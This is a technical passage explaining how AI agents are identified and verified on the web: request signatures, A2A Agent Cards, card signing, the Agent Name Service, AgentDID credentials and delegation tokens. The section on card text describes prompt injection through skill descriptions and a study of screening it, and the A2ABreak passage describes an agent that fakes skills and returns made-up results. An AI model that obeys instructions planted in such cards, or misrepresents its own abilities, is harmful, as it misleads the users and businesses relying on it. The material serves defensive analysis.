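The agent can prevent this by signing more of the request. If it signs the method and the path, the thief can only repeat the same kind of request to the same page. Signing the query string limits the thief further. To protect an order's contents, the agent also has to compute a digest of the request's body, put it in a header and sign that header. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests have no body, and because the agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

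Broader coverage has other drawbacks. An intermediary that reorders a query string breaks a signature over the full address. When one signature serves many requests, web compression lets the sender transmit it once and then refer back to it, but each fresh signature must be sent in full. Meunier and Major warn against reusing signatures to save those bytes, since a reusable signature works like a password until it expires.

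Very short signature lifetimes also cause problems when clocks are wrong. If an agent's clock runs 70 seconds slow and its signatures last 60 seconds, every signature will have expired before it arrives.

A verifier can block replay more directly by storing each nonce until its signature expires and rejecting any repeats. Longer lifetimes therefore require more storage. With 64-byte nonces, as in the test vector, a CDN receiving 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store 86.4 million nonces, or about 5.5 gigabytes, for a 24-hour lifetime, but only 60,000 nonces, or less than 4 megabytes, for a one-minute lifetime. It is harder to share the record among all the CDN's servers, which is necessary because a thief could otherwise use the same signature once at each of them. Cloudflare recommends that agents send a nonce but does not check it, and relies on short lifetimes instead.

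For a sensitive step such as payment, a single shop could prevent signature replay better than its CDN. It can answer the first request with an `Accept-Signature` header that asks for a new signature containing a nonce, though this adds a round trip. The shop would still need to reject any reused nonce.

### Stolen keys

A thief who obtains the private key can sign new requests to any site, with any expiry time. The protocol has no way to notify verifiers that a key has been revoked, so Example AI can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each verifier to fetch the directory again.

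The sample directories in the draft and in Cloudflare's guide both let verifiers keep a copy for one day (86,400 seconds). Suppose the shop fetches Example AI's directory at noon on Monday, and at 12:05 Example AI discovers the theft and removes the key. The shop will keep accepting the thief's requests until noon on Tuesday. A site that last fetched the directory on Monday morning will stop sooner.

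Example AI can shorten the delay by letting verifiers keep copies for only five minutes. Each busy verifier would then fetch the directory up to 288 times a day instead of once, and an outage at Example AI would affect its agents much sooner. Short signature lifetimes, which Meunier and Major describe as the only remedy that acts faster than the directory, do work faster against captured signatures, but they do little against someone who has the key and can keep making new ones.

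The delay can also exceed a day. Under the draft, a verifier must not discard its stored keys just because it can't reach the directory. Otherwise, a server failure at Example AI would cancel the company's keys everywhere at once. But the same rule seems to help a thief who can keep the directory offline, because verifiers would not learn that the stolen key has been removed from it.

### Fetching keys from an address that a stranger supplies

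To verify an unknown operator, a shop has to fetch a web address that the operator put in a header. This exposes the shop to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request for him. The shop's server can probably reach machines that outsiders can't, such as its stock database. If an attacker puts such a machine's internal address in `Signature-Agent`, a verifier that doesn't check the address will send the request from inside the shop's network. The fixed directory path limits the requests he can trigger, but the newer options let him choose the path as well.

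Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse private and internal addresses and to set limits on time, file size and number of keys. They also forbid verifiers from following redirects automatically, because a harmless-looking address could forward the request to an internal one.

An attacker can also aim the fetches at a third party. If the attacker sends 10,000 requests that all name the same directory, a simple verifier might fetch it 10,000 times. Verifiers should combine simultaneous fetches of the same directory into one and cache a failure for up to five minutes.

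Cloudflare largely avoids these problems by requiring operators to register their directories before it will verify them. This gives up the aim of working without prior contact, since Cloudflare does not verify even a correct signature from an unregistered operator. Critics have objected to giving a CDN that power.

### Verified, invalid and unverified

A signature check can end in three ways, and Meunier and Major advise verifiers to keep them apart.

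| Outcome | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature and the key pass | Example AI's agent requests the grinder's page with a fresh signature |
| Invalid | The signature, the covered parts, the key or the dates fail | Someone replays a signature that expired an hour ago |
| Unverified | The verifier lacks the information to decide | Example AI's directory is offline and the shop has no stored copy |

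These roughly match the labels confirmed, contradicted and undetermined that a shop can use for address checks, but an impostor's request isn't always classed as "invalid". If a thief names example-ai.test and signs with his own key, the shop finds no such key in Example AI's directory, and the draft classes the request as unverified. A genuine agent's request would get the same result if the agent started using a new key before the shop refreshed its stored directory. Fetching the directory again would help the shop tell the two apart.

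Unverified results also tend to occur together, because when an operator's directory fails, all its agents can become unverifiable at many sites within the same few hours. If Example AI's directory failed, a shop that treated unverified requests as fraudulent would turn away every customer who uses Example AI's agent. Meunier and Major recommend treating an unverified result as one signal among several and sending the request through the site's existing bot checks.

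Real systems don't always distinguish between an unknown key and a failed signature. Cloudflare offers operators a URL for testing their signatures. It returns status code 401 when it does not know the key, and it may return the same code when it knows the key but the signature fails.

An unsigned request belongs in none of the three rows. Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those from people, so the shop can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature.

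### From proposal to working-group draft

Web Bot Auth was in commercial use for more than a year before an IETF working group took it on. The IETF's record for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) lists a revision dated 15 April 2025. On 15 May, Cloudflare published the proposal on its blog, and Meunier announced two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group. One described the key directory and the `Signature-Agent` header, and the other how crawlers would use them.

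Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its Verified Bots programme on 1 July 2025. Rijo notes that on the same day Cloudflare opened a trial in which publishers could charge crawlers for each page. He does not think the timing was accidental, because a publisher has to know which crawler is requesting a page before it can charge for it. Cloudflare added the signed agents category on 28 August.

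The IETF moved more slowly, holding an exploratory meeting in July 2025. There, Google engineer Splitt described the shared system that fetches pages for Google's many products (*Google Crawl Infra @ IETF 123 web-bot-auth BoF*, 2025). Each team at Google sets how its own crawler identifies itself. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, and the group adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026. By then Meunier and Major had merged the two original drafts into one.

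Adoption means that the working group is now responsible for the protocol's text and can still change it. It does not make the protocol a standard. The adopted version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

Some of the changes so far have been fundamental. Early versions put a single address in `Signature-Agent`, while later ones require a labelled list so that several parties can sign one request. Identity has been based on the URL instead of the key only since the summer 2026 revision, which also added the rule about looking up URL and key together. Software written for an earlier version may not follow that rule.

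### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, comes closest to a count of agents that sign their requests. Only one of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did so. Seven published a stable User-Agent string and IP address ranges that sites could check, while six used browser-like names and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's.

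Several large companies have since started signing requests. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and published instructions for checking the agent's signatures in May. Google signs only some of the agent's requests, under the identity `https://agent.bot.goog`.

Meta appears to have begun signing some of its requests in October. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, saw signatures on some requests from Muse and from one of Meta's search crawlers, starting around 12 October. He described the number as relatively small and gave no percentage. Segura inferred from the traffic that Meta was testing signatures. Meta had announced nothing by the end of the month, and its public documentation still described only address checks.

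Even so, Meta's decision matters more than most because Meta and OpenAI together send the majority of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security can recognise, and because Muse had not previously identified itself to the sites it visited.

Intermediaries do most of the signature checking. Cloudflare validates signatures across its network. Akamai validates them at the edge of its network, then lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the verified bot. DataDome has added support for Meta's signatures. A small shop may therefore get signature checks from its provider without writing any code.

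The companies' instructions still conflict. Cloudflare's guide, updated on 27 August 2026, follows the older format and states that verification will fail if `Signature-Agent` contains a labelled list. The current draft requires that list, so an operator cannot follow both the draft and Cloudflare's guide. Google's instructions show the labelled form, so if Cloudflare's guide is accurate, Cloudflare cannot verify Google's signatures. Cloudflare's software may already accept the newer format, but an operator would have to test its requests to find out.

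Google advises sites to treat signatures as a supplement and to keep relying on IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings, because it does not sign every request and because sites have built decades of systems around the older checks. This is sensible for now, since a shop that refused every unsigned request naming Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones.

There seems to be no public measurement of how much web traffic carries a valid signature. The Agent Index counts products, and a single product may send more requests than all the others combined. Segura describes one company's agents as seen by one security firm. A site can roughly estimate its own signed traffic by counting logged requests with a `Signature-Agent` header, but it would also have to verify the signatures, since anyone can add that header with a meaningless signature.

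## Publishing an agent's operator and capabilities in a card

A signed web request can prove which operator's key signed it, but it doesn't describe the agent. An agent that wants to hand work to another agent needs that description before making contact. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol provides it in an Agent Card, a JSON file that lists who runs the agent, where to reach it and what it can do. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

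The card describes the agent that receives the work, so the parties in the coffee grinder example change roles. Suppose the shop runs a sales agent, and the user's agent, which Example AI operates, is trying to order through it. The shop now publishes the declaration, and Example AI's agent is the verifier.

### What a card contains

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client can look for the card at a fixed path on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also get the card from a registry or from its own configuration. The shop's card might look like this:

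```json
{
  "name": "Grinder Shop Sales Agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about coffee grinders and takes orders.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "provider": {"organization": "Grinder Shop Ltd", "url": "https://shop.test"},
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agent.shop.test/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
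  "securitySchemes": {
    "shopLogin": {"openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
      "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.shop.test/.well-known/openid-configuration"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "order", "name": "Order a grinder",
     "description": "Places an order for a grinder in stock.",
     "tags": ["shopping", "coffee"]}
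  ]
}
```

Every card must have eight of these ten fields. The other two, the provider and the security schemes, are optional, even though they identify the agent's operator and describe how a client logs in.

The `capabilities` field covers only protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its progress (`streaming`) or send updates to an address that the client supplies (`pushNotifications`). The `skills` field lists what the agent can do, with a name, description, keywords and sample requests for each skill.

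### How a client chooses and calls an agent

1. Example AI's agent fetches the card.
2. It gives the name, description and skills to its model, which decides whether the sales agent suits the task. A2A defines no formal meaning for skills, so a client needs either a model's judgement or its own table of which agent does what.
3. It goes down the list in `supportedInterfaces` and takes the first entry it can use. Each entry combines an address, a message format and a protocol version.
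4. It obtains the credential that the card calls for. This happens outside A2A, for example on the shop's login page.
5. It sends its message to the chosen address with the credential and a header giving the protocol version. The sales agent either answers directly or opens a task whose progress the client can follow.

The shop can also offer logged-in clients a fuller card, perhaps one that adds a skill for trade customers. No person needs to read either card.

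### Which fields anything checks

| Field | What tests it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and provider | Nothing in the protocol | Whether Grinder Shop Ltd wrote the card |
| Endpoint address | The encrypted connection, which shows that the server holds that domain name | Whether the domain belongs to the named provider |
| Protocol version and message format | The first call, which fails if they are wrong | Little |
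| Capability flags | The first use of the feature | How well the feature works |
| Security schemes | The first call, because the agent must authenticate every request | Whether the agent will misuse the credential |
| Skills and description | Nothing before the task, and afterwards only its result | Whether the agent has the skill, and what else it does with the data |

Most of the fields a client can test are those it needs to connect to the agent. The claims about who runs the agent and what it does well come without supporting evidence.

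*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026) models the protocol's states from its specification and searches for attacks that remain possible when every party follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard, including card signing. In one of the eleven attacks it found, an agent advertises skills it doesn't have, receives a task containing confidential data and returns made-up results without causing a protocol error. Under the specification, no field in a skill's entry holds proof that the agent has that skill, so the proof has to come from outside the card.

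### Signing a card, step by step

The card's optional `signatures` field holds one or more JSON Web Signatures, a common format for signing JSON data. The main difficulty is that a signature covers exact bytes, but two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order. The signer and the verifier therefore both have to convert the card to the same canonical text first.

1. The shop's software leaves out the `signatures` field and removes optional fields that hold only a default value.
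2. It sorts the field names alphabetically and strips the spaces between them, following a published scheme (RFC 8785).
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
4. It encodes the header and the canonical card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key. The header and signature then go into the `signatures` field.
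5. Example AI's agent receives the card and finds the public key, either in its own store or at the address in the header.
6. It repeats steps 1 and 2 on the card it received and checks the signature against the result.

Suppose part of the card starts like this:

```json
{"name": "Grinder Shop Sales Agent",
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false, "extensions": []}}
```

After steps 1 and 2 it becomes:

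```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":true},"name":"Grinder Shop Sales Agent"}
```

The empty `extensions` list disappears because it is a default value. But `"pushNotifications": false` stays because the shop set it explicitly, although leaving it out would have had the same effect. A library that gets this distinction wrong produces different text in step 6 and rejects genuine cards.

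The header from step 3, before encoding, might be:

```json
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"shop-2026","jku":"https://shop.test/agent-keys.json"}
```

Here `kid` names the key and `jku` is the address of the key file. The specification's signing rules don't require that address to be connected to the provider. In the specification's sample card, the agent is at georoute-agent.example.com, the provider's website is www.examplegeoservices.com and the key file is on example.com. These are placeholder names, but a real card with a similar mix of domains would satisfy the rules.

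The rules also don't require a creation or expiry time, unlike the rules for Web Bot Auth signatures. An old card therefore still passes signature checks until the shop withdraws the key. If the shop abandons an endpoint and a thief later acquires that address, the thief can circulate the old card with its valid signature.

Developers don't have to write the signing code. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building framework, describes a client whose developer supplies a function that looks up keys and a list of permitted algorithms. The list stops an attacker from choosing an algorithm that the client would check wrongly. The client accepts a card if at least one signature passes, so a shop that is changing keys can sign with both the old key and the new one. An altered card, an unknown key and a forbidden algorithm all produce the same error message, so the client's log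 alone won't show whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

### How many cards exist

Public cards are rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. They probed registered domains, so they would probably have missed cards served only from a subdomain, such as agent.shop.test, and they would also have missed cards that companies share only with partners.

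In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) searched for cards among companies that offer programming interfaces, where cards are more likely. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 (0.3%) served a card. Fifteen of those cards were at an address that A2A abandoned in July 2025 and that current clients do not check.

Lane reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every structural check for version 1.0. But his checks seem to be written for an older format. He marks a card as wrong for having `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, or for lacking a top-level `url`, which version 1.0 dropped. A correct current card could therefore fail. Some of the other faults he lists are real under either version, such as a missing name or skills in the wrong structure.

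Some of the cards that passed don't lead to an A2A agent. The card from Pydantic, a software company, points to a server for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Lane concludes that companies want a standard way to describe their services to agents and that the A2A card is the best-known format.

No published count of signed cards seems to exist. AgentLair (2026) states that almost none are signed, but it sells trust reports on agents and therefore has a commercial interest in saying so.

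### What to do with an unsigned card

Signing was still optional when the legal study *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) consulted the specification on 2 November 2026. The specification recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present, but an attacker can easily defeat this check by deleting the signature. AG2's client therefore rejects every unsigned card once its developer has switched on verification.

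If AgentLair is right, a client that rejected every unsigned card would have almost no agents to call. It would do better to set the rule for each provider. If Example AI knows that the shop signs its cards, its agent should treat a missing signature as a failure. If it doesn't know, an unsigned card fetched over an encrypted connection from shop.test still shows that whoever controls shop.test published it. The shop's web pages give the same assurance, which is enough for asking about a grinder. Before sending payment details, the agent needs another reason to trust the domain. If the unsigned card came from someone else's catalogue, the agent should fetch the original from the shop.

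*Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a page on specification.website about a related kind of catalogue file, argues that signing the file adds nothing to an encrypted connection unless the client can find the key independently of the file. If the key is on the same server as the card, an attacker who takes over the server can replace both. The site publishes its own catalogue unsigned for this reason. The argument holds for a card fetched directly from its source. But once a registry or cache passes the card on, the encryption of the original connection no longer protects it, and the signature is still attached.

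To trust a signer, the client needs to have got the signer's key, or the domain that publishes it, from somewhere other than the card, such as a contract, earlier dealings or a registry that checks its members. It also needs a reason to rely on the organisation that holds the key. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) treats this as a separate decision, made after the signature check passes. Even a trusted signer's card only describes the agent. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties the card to the running software.

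### A copied card with a different endpoint

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists the cloning of legitimate agents, which it calls "shadowing", among A2A's risks. A thief could copy the shop's card, change the endpoint from agent.shop.test to agent.thief.test and get the copy into a catalogue. The descriptions would still be the shop's own, so nothing in them would alert the client's model to the fraud. The encrypted connection to agent.thief.test would also work, because the thief owns that domain.

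The copied card still directs the client to the shop's real login page. Example AI's agent logs in there, receives a genuine token and sends it to the thief with the order and the delivery address. If the token works for anyone who holds it, as many tokens do, the thief can use it at the real shop.

Whether a signature prevents this depends on how the client checks it. The first two of the three clients in the table fetch the key from the address given in the card's own header.

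| What the thief does with the signature | Client that checks signatures only when present | Client that requires a signature | Client that requires the shop's known key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shop's signature in place | Rejects the card | Rejects the card | Rejects the card |
| Deletes it | Accepts the card | Rejects the card | Rejects the card |
| Replaces it with his own | Accepts the card | Accepts the card | Rejects the card |

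A client that checks the signature with the key in the card learns only that the card's author controls a key the author chose. The thief passes this check because he signed the card with his own key. A client can tell that the wrong party signed only if it already knows the shop's key or knows that the key must come from shop.test.

When Example AI's agent first deals with the shop, it may have no key to compare. It can still get the shop's domain from a source it trusts, such as the user, and fetch the card from that domain. It can also check whether the endpoint's domain matches the provider's. A mismatch is only a warning, because an honest shop may run its agent on a hosting company's domain.

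Knowing the right domain doesn't help if the thief has broken into the shop's server and changed the card. The client can detect the change by checking the card's signature, provided it has stored the shop's public key and the thief hasn't obtained the private key. AG2 advises operators to keep the private key out of the process that serves the card.

### Instructions in the card's text

An attacker can also use the card's text for prompt injection, which means putting commands in material that a model will read. The client's model reads the card while deciding what to do, and language models don't reliably separate information from instructions. For example, an attacker could write a skill description that includes a command to ignore other agents, or to include the user's earlier messages with the order.

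Guirao Aguilera and colleagues quote a real card from emc2ai.io, which promotes an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its marketing claims include a line that "Einstein should be the top recommendation", which addresses the model choosing an agent but is mild enough that it could pass as advertising. Two annotators read all 310 cards and, after settling their differences, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text and did not test the agents' behaviour.

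A signature stops an outsider from adding such a line to the shop's card, because the altered text no longer matches the signature. It doesn't help if the shop itself is hostile, because it only shows who signed the card. The shop can write the line and sign the card with its own key, and every check will pass, even for a client that stored that key long ago.

One defence is to screen cards before the main model sees them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a system that checks the card's format, applies fixed rules (for instance, against invisible characters) and then asks a separate model for a verdict. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that takes control of it can at most cause a wrong verdict.

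With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the system detected 97.0% of 600 attacks that the researchers had inserted into real cards, and it wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards. It did less well on the 310 cards as published. It caught 25 of the 28 that the annotators distrusted but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false.

The detection rate depends heavily on which model acts as judge. On a separate set of 260 invented attack cards, GPT-5.5 detected 92.3% and the small open model Mistral Nemo detected 25.8%. Both figures may overstate how well the system would work in practice, since a real attacker could keep rewording a card until it passed. The tests also measured only whether the judge noticed the attack text, so they don't show how often a missed card would have changed an agent's choice.

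The judge reads only the first 6 kilobytes of the selected text. That covers more than 95% of the real cards completely, but an attacker could put instructions after that point. A client that uses such a screen should pass its main model only the text the judge has read.

A client can also limit the damage from a harmful card that its checks miss. Ordinary code can choose the endpoint and handle the login, so the model needs only the descriptions. If a separate server enforces the user's $150 limit, the text of a card can't raise it.

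### A card for the calling agent

A shop that receives a signed request under Web Bot Auth learns a web address and a key, but not what the bot wants or how fast it will send requests. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file that would tell it. Unlike an A2A card, this Signature Agent Card describes the agent that makes the call. Example AI's might be:

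```json
{
  "client_id": "https://example-ai.test/shopping-agent",
  "client_name": "Example AI Shopping Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@example-ai.test"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://example-ai.test/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "shopping",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps",
    "ips_uri": "https://example-ai.test/ips.json"
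  }
}
```

The `trigger` value means that a user's request starts each visit. The next three lines give the purpose, a claim that the agent obeys robots.txt, and the expected number of requests per second. The last line links to the agent's network addresses.

A signed request can point to this card. The shop fetches the card without following redirects, and the card's `client_id` must exactly match its address. The shop then fetches the keys from `jwks_uri`. Each key should come with a signature made with the matching private key, which is the proof Cloudflare requires of key directories, and the shop should ignore keys without one.

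The shop can check more of this card than Example AI's agent can check of an A2A card, because the agent described in this card visits the shop. The shop's logs record the agent's actual request rate and network addresses, and whether it requests pages that robots.txt disallows. The shop can't use them to check the agent's stated purpose, because it doesn't see what happens to the data afterwards.

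Software can't yet compare all these claims automatically because the draft has no settled format for the expected rate or vocabulary for purposes. Nearly every field is optional, and leaving out the robots.txt claim counts as not promising to obey robots.txt. Guerreiro and colleagues revised the draft on 27 October 2026. It is their own proposal and not yet a working-group document.

It also defines a registry, a plain text file with one entry per line. An entry can be the address of a card or key directory, or a whole card written into the line. Anyone can publish such a list, even in a public code repository, so a shop wouldn't have to depend on one CDN's register of bots. But the format has no field for what the publisher checked before adding an entry, so a shop that gives listed bots better treatment has to find that out separately.

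### Showing each client only some capabilities

A public card shows competitors and attackers everything the agent offers. A2A reduces this exposure by allowing a fuller card for logged-in clients, so the shop can leave sensitive skills out of the public version. Another draft proposes the SD-Card, an Agent Card that lets the agent reveal selected fields without invalidating the original signature. It uses the Selective Disclosure JSON Web Token, an existing format for signed data.

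If the sales agent can take orders, quote trade prices and issue refunds, the signer combines each skill's description with a random value and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. It then signs the list of three hashes. To take an order from Example AI's agent, the sales agent sends the signed list with the description and random value for ordering only. Example AI's agent recomputes that hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The other two hashes reveal only that the list has other entries. The random values prevent Example AI's agent from identifying those skills by hashing likely descriptions and looking for a match.

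If the shop signs its own cards, it can get much the same result more simply by writing and signing a shorter card for each client. Selective disclosure becomes useful when someone else signs, such as an auditor who has tested all three skills, because the sales agent can show one tested skill without asking the auditor for a new signature each time.

The draft is also meant to stop clients from linking an agent's separate dealings. The agent would need a separately signed copy of the list for each client, because two clients that receive the same signed list can compare signatures and see that they met the same agent, even if some fields are hidden.

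Hidden skills can also matter to the client. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe skills that look harmless individually but are dangerous in combination, such as reading a customer's files and sending messages to outside addresses. A client that sees only the first skill can't detect the dangerous combination. For a sensitive task, the client should ask for the full list of skills and use a different agent if this one refuses.

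## Finding evidence for claims a signature does not prove

A valid signature ties a request or a card to a key, and sometimes ties the key to a web domain. A verifier may also want to know which company is behind the domain, how well the agent works, what its user allowed, or whether an AI model is involved. The operator's signature doesn't prove any of these things, so the evidence has to come from a third party or from the verifier's own tests.

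### Tying an operator to a registered name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) connects an agent's name to a domain, a certificate and a public log. The Linux Foundation adopted it as a project on 10 November 2026, with support from eleven organisations. The project's website describes the specifications as drafts under active development (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*). *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) set out the whole process in April, but that draft has expired and the newer documents may differ in places.

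Suppose the grinder shop registers version 1.2.0 of its sales agent.

1. The shop sends a registration authority the agent's domain (agent.shop.test), its version number, the address where it takes requests, and a certificate request containing a public key.
2. The authority checks that the shop controls the domain by asking it to put a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server. Websites already obtain their encryption certificates this way.
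3. The authority arranges two certificates. A public certificate company issues an ordinary one for agent.shop.test, and a private issuer provides one containing the name `ans://v1.2.0.agent.shop.test`.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. The shop adds several DNS records to its domain, including one that points to the log entry.

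Example AI's agent can then decide how much to check. At the "bronze" level it validates the ordinary certificate, as a browser would. At "silver" it also compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the shop's DNS records, and at "gold" it checks the log as well. These levels describe the client's checks, so two clients can reach different levels when checking the same agent.

The log check needs very little data. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains. The log's operator signs that final hash. To prove that the shop's entry is present, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the client recomputes the final one. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is less than a kilobyte. If anyone has altered the entry, the client's result won't match the signed hash.

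### What domain control shows about a company

Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier. A thief has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it, so the agent can't tell the thief from the supplier.

The required parts of ANS don't solve this problem. The thief controls his domain, so he can pass the authority's check, receive both certificates and appear in the log. A client that carries out every check up to gold confirms that it has reached the registered agent for the thief's domain. It still has to get the supplier's domain from another source.

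A domain control check shows that someone could change the domain's records or website at the time. That person could be the shop's owner, a web agency or an intruder. The check doesn't establish a company's legal name, or even that a company exists.

An operator can choose to add stronger evidence, such as a certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation, or a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a legally registered organisation. The original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had the registration authority validate the legal entity behind each agent. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), the current specification requires only a domain name and has postponed its rules for the legal identifier. AI agents write that site's articles and nobody reviews them before publication,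 so these claims need checking against the specification. If they are right, ANS has become easier to automate but less useful to a shop that needs to identify the legal entity behind an agent in order to sue.

GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS and employs Courtney, sells domain names. It also runs an agent registry under the standard, according to its *Discover Verified*, and in *Building trust at internet scale* it promises to make registering an agent as straightforward as registering a domain. An operator can put many agents under a domain it already has, so ANS wouldn't require a new purchase for each agent. But GoDaddy would still benefit if every operator needed a domain and a registry.

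Its chief strategy and legal officer claims more for the standard than the April draft supports. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) writes that ANS lets a business check whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Under the draft, an operator must register each software change as a new version, but nobody inspects the running program. Courtney and colleagues leave that inspection to future work. If the shop replaced its agent's model without registering the change, both certificates and the log entry would remain valid.

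Sine also describes a supplier that buys a company's purchasing agent and makes it favour the supplier's products. The draft describes three ways to detect a change of control: the authority repeats the domain check at each renewal or new version, a monitor watches the domain's ownership record, and the authority looks for a new provider registering the same domain. All three could miss the change if the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain.

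ANS also depends on the companies that run it. One company may operate both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge an entry with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's final hash on a separate public ledger. This would make old entries hard to rewrite, but it wouldn't stop the company from adding false new ones.

### A test score inside a credential

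Operators can describe their agents' skills however they like, so a verifier may prefer a test result signed by someone other than the operator. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides for this with two existing web standards, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder creates without applying to a central registry, together with a document listing the holder's public keys. AgentDID records these identifiers on the Ethereum blockchain. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder of such an identifier.

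The process works as follows:

1. The operator creates an identifier for the agent and two key pairs. One key manages the identifier, and the other signs the agent's everyday messages, so a thief who steals the everyday key can't take over the identifier.
2. The agent sends an issuer a signed list of claims about itself.
3. The issuer tests the claims. It sends test queries to each tool, runs a standard benchmark and checks the model by looking for a watermark, a detectable statistical pattern, in text the agent writes.
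4. The issuer signs a credential containing the results.
5. When another agent wants to check the credential, it sends a random number. The agent returns the credential and the number under its everyday signature.
6. The verifier looks up the agent's key, checks both signatures, and confirms that the credential is about this agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer it trusts.

The sample credential lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for AI agents. This is the average of four results: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a simulated web shop, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. For the coffee grinder, the web shop score is more relevant than the average.

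Now suppose the operator switches to a cheaper model. The credential includes the agent's identifier and the benchmark version, but not the model's name. The identifier and keys stay the same after the switch, so every check in step 6 still passes. The credential then proves only that the issuer once attributed a score of 0.785 to an agent with this identifier, and doesn't show how the new model would perform.

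Adding the model's version to the credential would help only if the verifier could tell which model was running. The watermark test isn't enough for that, because it works only with models that produce a suitable watermark, and an agent could send the test prompt to the approved model while using a cheaper one for its customers. A short expiry date would limit how long an old score could be used, but the issuer would have to repeat its tests more often.

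AgentDID does check the agent at the time of use. The verifier asks the agent to summarise a fresh piece of text, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another, all before a deadline. A correct answer shows that the agent is online and can handle a small task. The test doesn't measure the planning or shopping skills behind the 0.785, so the cheaper model could probably pass it too.

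The paper's full title calls the system "trustless", but its security analysis assumes that the issuer is honest. The blockchain removes the need for a central registry of keys. The verifier still has to trust that the issuer ran the benchmark and reported the score correctly.

Xu and colleagues tested the system's speed and cost on an Ethereum test network. Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs ran it at once. Their prototype issuer fills in a prepared template when an agent asks for a credential, so the experiments don't test whether the scores in real credentials would be accurate.

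### One purchase with a spending limit

An agent can show what a user has allowed it to do by carrying a delegation token, a signed record of that permission issued by a server where the user has logged in. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for these tokens. It extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people sign in to many websites with one account. OIDC-A is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard.

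In the coffee grinder example, the user could log in to a wallet company and approve a purchase of up to $150. The wallet company's server would then sign a token like this and give it to Example AI's agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.wallet.test",
  "sub": "example-ai-shopping-agent",
  "aud": "https://shop.test",
  "exp": 1795824000,
  "jti": "grant-8841",
  "agent_type": "assistant",
  "agent_model": "model-m",
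  "agent_provider": "example-ai.test",
  "agent_instance_id": "run-7731",
  "delegator_sub": "user-5512",
  "delegation_purpose": "Buy one coffee grinder",
  "delegation_constraints":
    {"max_total": 150, "currency": "USD", "max_orders": 1}
}
```

The first five fields name the server that issued the token, the agent, the shop that may accept it, the expiry time (the end of 27 November 2026, UTC) and the grant. The next four describe the agent, and the rest describe what the user approved.

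The purchase then continues in four steps:

1. The agent finds the grinder for $139 plus $9 delivery and sends the shop an order with the token. Example AI's signature on the request shows which operator is calling.
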